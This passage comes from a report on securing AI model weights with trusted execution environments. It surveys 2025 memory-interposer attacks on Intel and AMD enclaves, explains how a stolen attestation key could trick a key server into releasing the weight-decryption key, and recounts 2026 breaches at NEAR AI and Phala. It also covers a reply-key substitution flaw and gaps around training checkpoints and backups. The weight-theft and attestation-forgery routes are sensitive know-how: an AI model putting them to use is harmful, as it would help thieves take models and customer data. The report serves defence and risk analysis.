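| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Readable enclave data on Intel; on AMD, a way for an altered virtual machine to pass attestation | About $50 |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue University | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | A machine's attestation key | Under $1,000 |
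| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Secret keys, including Intel attestation keys | Under $1,000 |

The chip makers did not dispute that the attacks worked. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop someone who tampers with the memory connection, and AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail. NVIDIA also says its confidential GPUs are not designed to protect against physical attacks.

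The equipment for an attack costs less than $1,000, which will not deter anyone when model weights may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. A thief would also need skill, time and access to a server. The data centre controls that access with guards, cameras and staff checks. The reference design lists data-centre staff as untrusted, but a developer using the processors tested in 2025 has to trust those staff or their supervisors.

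A stolen attestation key does more damage than a single stolen memory image. The thief can use it to sign a statement that an ordinary computer is a genuine enclave running the approved loader. If the key server accepts any genuine Intel machine, it will release the 32-byte data key to that computer, and the thief can decrypt a copy of the weights taken from storage. The thief could extract the attestation key from a server bought second-hand, without entering the data centre where the model runs. A key server that accepts only a fixed list of the owner's machines would refuse a statement signed with that key.

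Phala, which sells computing inside TEEs, wrote in response to WireTap that "trust collapses" once someone extracts these keys. It said its own service was unaffected, but that it would move from SGX to Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. TEE.fail then defeated TDX by a similar method. It also showed that a forged TDX attestation undermines the protection of an attached NVIDIA GPU, because the customer relies on software in the virtual machine to check the GPU.

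Phala responded to the DDR5 attack with a proposal called Proof-of-Cloud, which would verify each machine's physical location and revoke compromised or relocated hardware. This would make it harder for a thief to use a stolen server elsewhere. It would also rely on the cloud provider to guard the building, as Anthropic's design already did.

Anthropic's 2025 system did not depend on encrypted memory, so the three attacks did not disprove anything Anthropic had claimed about it. But they suggest that even with encrypted memory, Anthropic would still have to trust data-centre staff. Decrypting the weights only inside the accelerator would help more, because the accelerator's memory usually sits in the same package as the chip, where it is hard to insert an interposer.

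### The breaches at NEAR AI and Phala

Two companies that sell confidential inference reported break-ins in November 2026, and neither attacker needed an interposer.

At NEAR AI, an attacker used a flaw in SGLang, the model-serving program, to run code on one inference server. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) states that on 8 November the attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including requests in confidential mode. The attacker reached other systems from that server and downloaded the account details of about 100 users, along with chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents that were running outside the TEE. The company found no sign that anyone had read stored private conversations or uploaded files.

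The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) quotes NEAR AI's explanation that confidential computing "protects data from the operator and the host" but not from a flaw in the software inside the environment. The isolation and attestation had worked, and customers could verify which code was running, but an attacker got in through a flaw in that code.

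The cause was partly a configuration mistake. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that SGLang has administrative functions that should be password-protected, but NEAR AI had never set a password. A bug in the company's own proxy then let an outside request reach those functions. The settings were public, and teemoon, an app company that had reviewed every NEAR AI image since July, noted the missing password in August. In September it observed that only the proxy kept outsiders away from the functions. It did not find the bug in the proxy or recognise that one of the functions could run an attacker's code.

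In the reference design's terms, this is an introduced risk, and it is directly relevant to Anthropic's condition that the loader must "run correctly". SGLang is a full serving program, and a small loader would leave most of SGLang's functions outside the boundary.

Phala's breach came to light after the security company Dragos put fake passwords and tracking links into about two million prompts and sent them to AI providers. Each password or link appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have read that prompt. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many providers, then removed three of them. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* and Miller include Phala among the three but disagree about the other two. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports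 that OpenRouter named none of them.

According to ENTER.CO's summary of Phala's account, an attacker compromised a server that handled requests for a DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November. The attacker also took application credentials from the affected virtual machines. Miller reports that the server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, and that the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. He thinks proper use of the TEE should have stopped the attack.

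The Phala breach shows that a company can sell confidential inference while running a production server without the full protection. It provides little evidence about whether TEEs can resist a hostile host. Miller adds that an independent developer had previously reported that production traffic at Phala was passing through software in a bypass mode. A customer could detect this only if the client software checked every server's attestation and refused to send prompts to any server that failed.

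Phala had a different problem in June 2026, a breach involving its key server. According to its post-mortem, a flaw in the control system let an attacker replace the start-up script on other customers' virtual machines with one that copied their secrets. Phala found that this affected only machines using its "off-chain" key server, not those using the "on-chain" version, which records its rules on a blockchain. The attestation system was also unaffected. Hardware isolation did not protect the affected customers, because the attacker's script ran inside their own machines, which had access to the secrets.

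Miller also describes a weakness involving the servers between the customer and the enclave. Venice, a company that resells private inference, encrypts each prompt to the enclave, but the key for encrypting the answer was sent outside that encryption, and Venice's server rewrote the key on every request. An employee, or a hacker who had taken over the server, could have substituted a different key and read the answer. Four volunteer reviews of the code since March, including one by Miller, had missed this. In a design that lists the API server as untrusted, the customer's software has to protect the reply key as carefully as the prompt.

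These smaller providers publish their code, but it has not yet had much professional scrutiny. Miller knows of one professional audit, from 2025, of the software underlying NEAR AI's and Phala's systems, and of no bug bounty programme for private inference services. Apple, Google and Meta have far larger security teams, so the smaller providers' record is a poor guide to how often the large services will fail, although the same mistakes could happen there.

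### What the designs leave out

A thief looks for the easiest copy of the weights, which may be nowhere near the inference servers.

Training is the largest omission. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cover only inference, and also leave out fine-tuning and research into how a model works internally, all of which need readable weights. Suppose a developer trains the 2 TB model for 90 days and saves it every hour:

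90 × 24 × 2 TB = 4,320 TB

That is 2,160 copies of the weights. The later ones are the most valuable, but a thief needs only one. The developer will probably delete most of them, and someone has to check that this happens. Training inside an enclave could keep the weights even from the developer's own staff, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the design of such a system to others.

Backups are outside the scope too. An unencrypted backup made before the owner prepared the model for confidential inference stays readable however well the enclave works. So does any other plaintext copy, such as one on an engineer's test server or in the storage used to move the model from training to deployment. The trusted GPUs that OpenAI wanted would protect research machines only if the researchers' own programs could not copy the weights out.

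The designs also offer little protection against a competitor who trains an imitation on the model's answers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call for defences against extracting a deployed model but give no method. Encryption can't prevent this copying, because every paying customer, including the competitor, can read the answers they receive. Hiding prompts from the developer may make the copying harder to detect, because a developer that sees only the number and size of requests has less evidence that someone is collecting training data.
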